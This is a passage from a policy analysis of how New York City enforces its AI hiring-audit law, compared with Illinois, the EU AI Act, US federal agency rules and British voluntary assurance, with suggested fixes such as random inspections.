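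Few people would probably have complained even if the telephone line had worked. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and a description of any notice they received. An applicant whose employer committed the worst violation, sending no notice at all, is unlikely to know that the employer used a tool, let alone its name.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who ran the department at the time, told a city council committee that it had not received a significant number of complaints. She acknowledged that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the job. The department later told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Because most test calls did not reach the right place, the lack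 of complaints is very weak evidence that violations were not widespread.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

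These are potential violations, and a proper investigation might rule some out. One company could also account for more than one of them, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Still, a few borderline cases can't explain the difference between one and 17, especially since the department had not followed its own review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

The result is more worrying because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. All of them had at least tried to comply, so the review didn't cover employers that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations are likely to be.

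The state auditors also concluded that the law lets the department look for violations without waiting for a complaint, although Wright and colleagues had understood that it did not. If the auditors are right, the city had the power to do more and rarely used it.

### What the city has changed since

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, check that employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a way to find unreported violations, or fully investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement to follow. They work for a firm that sells these audits and would gain from such enforcement, but their account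 of what the department refused is credible because it is unflattering.

The department promised to handle complaints better, but that will do little about violations that applicants can't see. The proposals it turned down matter more because they dealt with those violations.

After that reply, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became head of the department in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the new mayor has given the department a larger budget, more staff and a data analysis division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

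This makes fines more likely than they were under an agency with no budget for the task. But hiring software could easily come last among Levine's priorities, because the others include hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, all of which anger customers who know they have a grievance.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a city department to study how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It doesn't cover private employers. The report is due three months after the study ends, but the law sets no date for finishing the study, so the report has no fixed deadline.

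### Whether hiring became fairer

No study appears to have measured whether Local Law 144 changed who gets interviews or jobs. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes it impossible for researchers to know whether it has reduced or increased discrimination, because nobody knows which employers use the tools.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One employer that answered the Cornell researchers used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. This is third-level evidence, since the law changed a decision about a real system. Applicants benefited only if the recruiters who replaced the software were less biased, and no law requires an audit of human recruiters.

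"Impossible" is probably too strong. Researchers could send fictitious applications to employers in New York and in similar cities without such a law, with men's and women's names on otherwise identical CVs. They wouldn't need to know which employers used software. They would need a great many applications, however. Suppose employers elsewhere invite 10% of the men and 8% of the women to an interview, and the law has halved the gap in New York, to 10% and 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each of the four groups would need

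(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 26,000

applications, or about 105,000 in total. Even then, New York's employers might have differed from the others before the law took effect, and it is too late to send applications in 2022.

Employers' own records would be much better, because they cover real applicants and outcomes and in many cases go back before 2023. A city that can require an audit could also require employers to share those records for research, with names removed.

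Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer can comply with New York's Local Law 144 by publishing a bad audit result, but using a discriminatory tool in Illinois is illegal whatever the employer publishes. Illinois does not require an audit, however, so a rejected applicant there may find it hard to prove that the tool discriminates. Combining Illinois's ban with New York's audit requirement would work better than either rule alone.

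### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Union's AI Act covers far more than one audit a year. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including software for choosing job applicants and for deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and it attaches duties to each stage of such a system's life. As adopted in 2024, the main ones are:

| Stage | Duty | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them | Provider |
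| Data and training | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Provider |
| Testing | Test the system against measures and limits chosen in advance | Provider |
| Release | Complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act, and register the system | Provider |
| First use | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Public bodies and some companies |
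| Use | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Provider and user |
| Withdrawal | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | Provider |

The Act places most of the work on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name and so can change the software. New York places it on employers, who often can't see the training data. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

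Like Local Law 144, the Act sets no minimum for the impact ratio or any other measure of fairness, so a provider chooses its own limits. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and benefits, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, much as a Canadian department scores its own impact assessment. The Act requires an outside body to take part only in certain cases, such as some biometric systems.

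A provider can also decide its system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. But the 2024 text requires the provider to write down its reasons and register the system, and it doesn't allow this exemption for software that profiles people. This is a clear improvement on New York, where an employer can decide the law doesn't apply to it without leaving any record.

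The Act's bans, including one on most software that infers workers' emotions, have applied since February 2025. The duties on companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready.

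Waiting for standards is defensible, since New York began without adequate ones and got audits based on random numbers. But people go without the protection in the meantime. Systems that public authorities already use have even longer to comply, until August 2030 under the 2024 text, so a benefits office could keep a biased tool for years. On either timetable, the high-risk duties are too new for there to be evidence on whether anyone fares better because of them.

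### Duties for American agencies, and a British market

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum setting rules for American federal agencies' own "high-impact" AI systems, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, after which they were supposed to stop using any system that fell short.

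On paper, this is a release gate, and unlike Local Law 144, it imposes a consequence on the system itself. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a system if the agency reports the waiver and publishes a summary. That officer may also be responsible for getting the agency to use more AI. The number of waivers, and what happened to the systems that received them, would be more informative about the rules than a count of completed assessments.

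Britain has no general law requiring AI audits. Under its 2025 roadmap, the government instead relies on companies choosing to buy assurance, and aims to improve the quality of that assurance through professional standards. A voluntary market avoids the cost of useless compulsory audits, and customers such as hospitals and banks can insist on evidence before they buy. It works less well for hiring software, because applicants who are wrongly rejected have no say in which assurance the employer buys.

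### Are legal duties worth the cost?

Compulsory audits cost money that employers could spend on better recruitment, and small firms are hit hardest. An audit that relies on invented scores wastes the whole fee. Employers can share the cost by pooling data, but the result is then less informative for each of them. A city could exempt employers with few applicants, because their ratios would mostly reflect chance.

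Narrow measures are a more serious problem, because an employer can improve the number without helping anyone. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. The employer could raise the ratio to 0.81 by advancing only 37 men, which would reject 13 more men at that stage without advancing any more women. The law also ignores age and disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could receive an excellent audit. Covering more groups would help, but more ratios would then be low by chance.

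Box-ticking is hard to avoid in any compulsory scheme. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist, with little measurable effect on deaths, and the city's review of 32 companies suggests that inspectors can also treat checks as a formality. Public bodies have limited staff, so checking whether a summary is on the right web page leaves them less time to test the software.

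Even so, the case for legal duties is stronger than New York's experience indicates. Local Law 144 has hardly had a fair trial, because the city gave the enforcing agency no money, most test complaints never reached it, and employers decided for themselves whether the law applied. The law still made 116 audits public, probably more than researchers could have obtained by asking. Outsiders exposed most of the failures in the study of 480 AI incidents, and published audits give them something to start from. Voluntary promises have problems too, as Meta's weaker results for job and credit ads suggest.

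Several fixes would cost little. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and the agency to keep all the audits on one public website. Neither step would catch an employer that claims the law doesn't cover it. To catch those employers, the city would have to make every large employer state whether it uses software to assess applicants and, if so, why the law doesn't apply. It would be much easier to punish an employer for a false statement than for a missing web page.

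The city could also choose employers for inspection at random. If inspectors examined 100 employers and found violations at 20, they could estimate the overall violation rate at 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points, which is far more than anyone knows now. Random selection would also let researchers fairly compare hiring a year later at inspected employers and at those not yet inspected, although they would need many more than 100 employers to detect a modest change.
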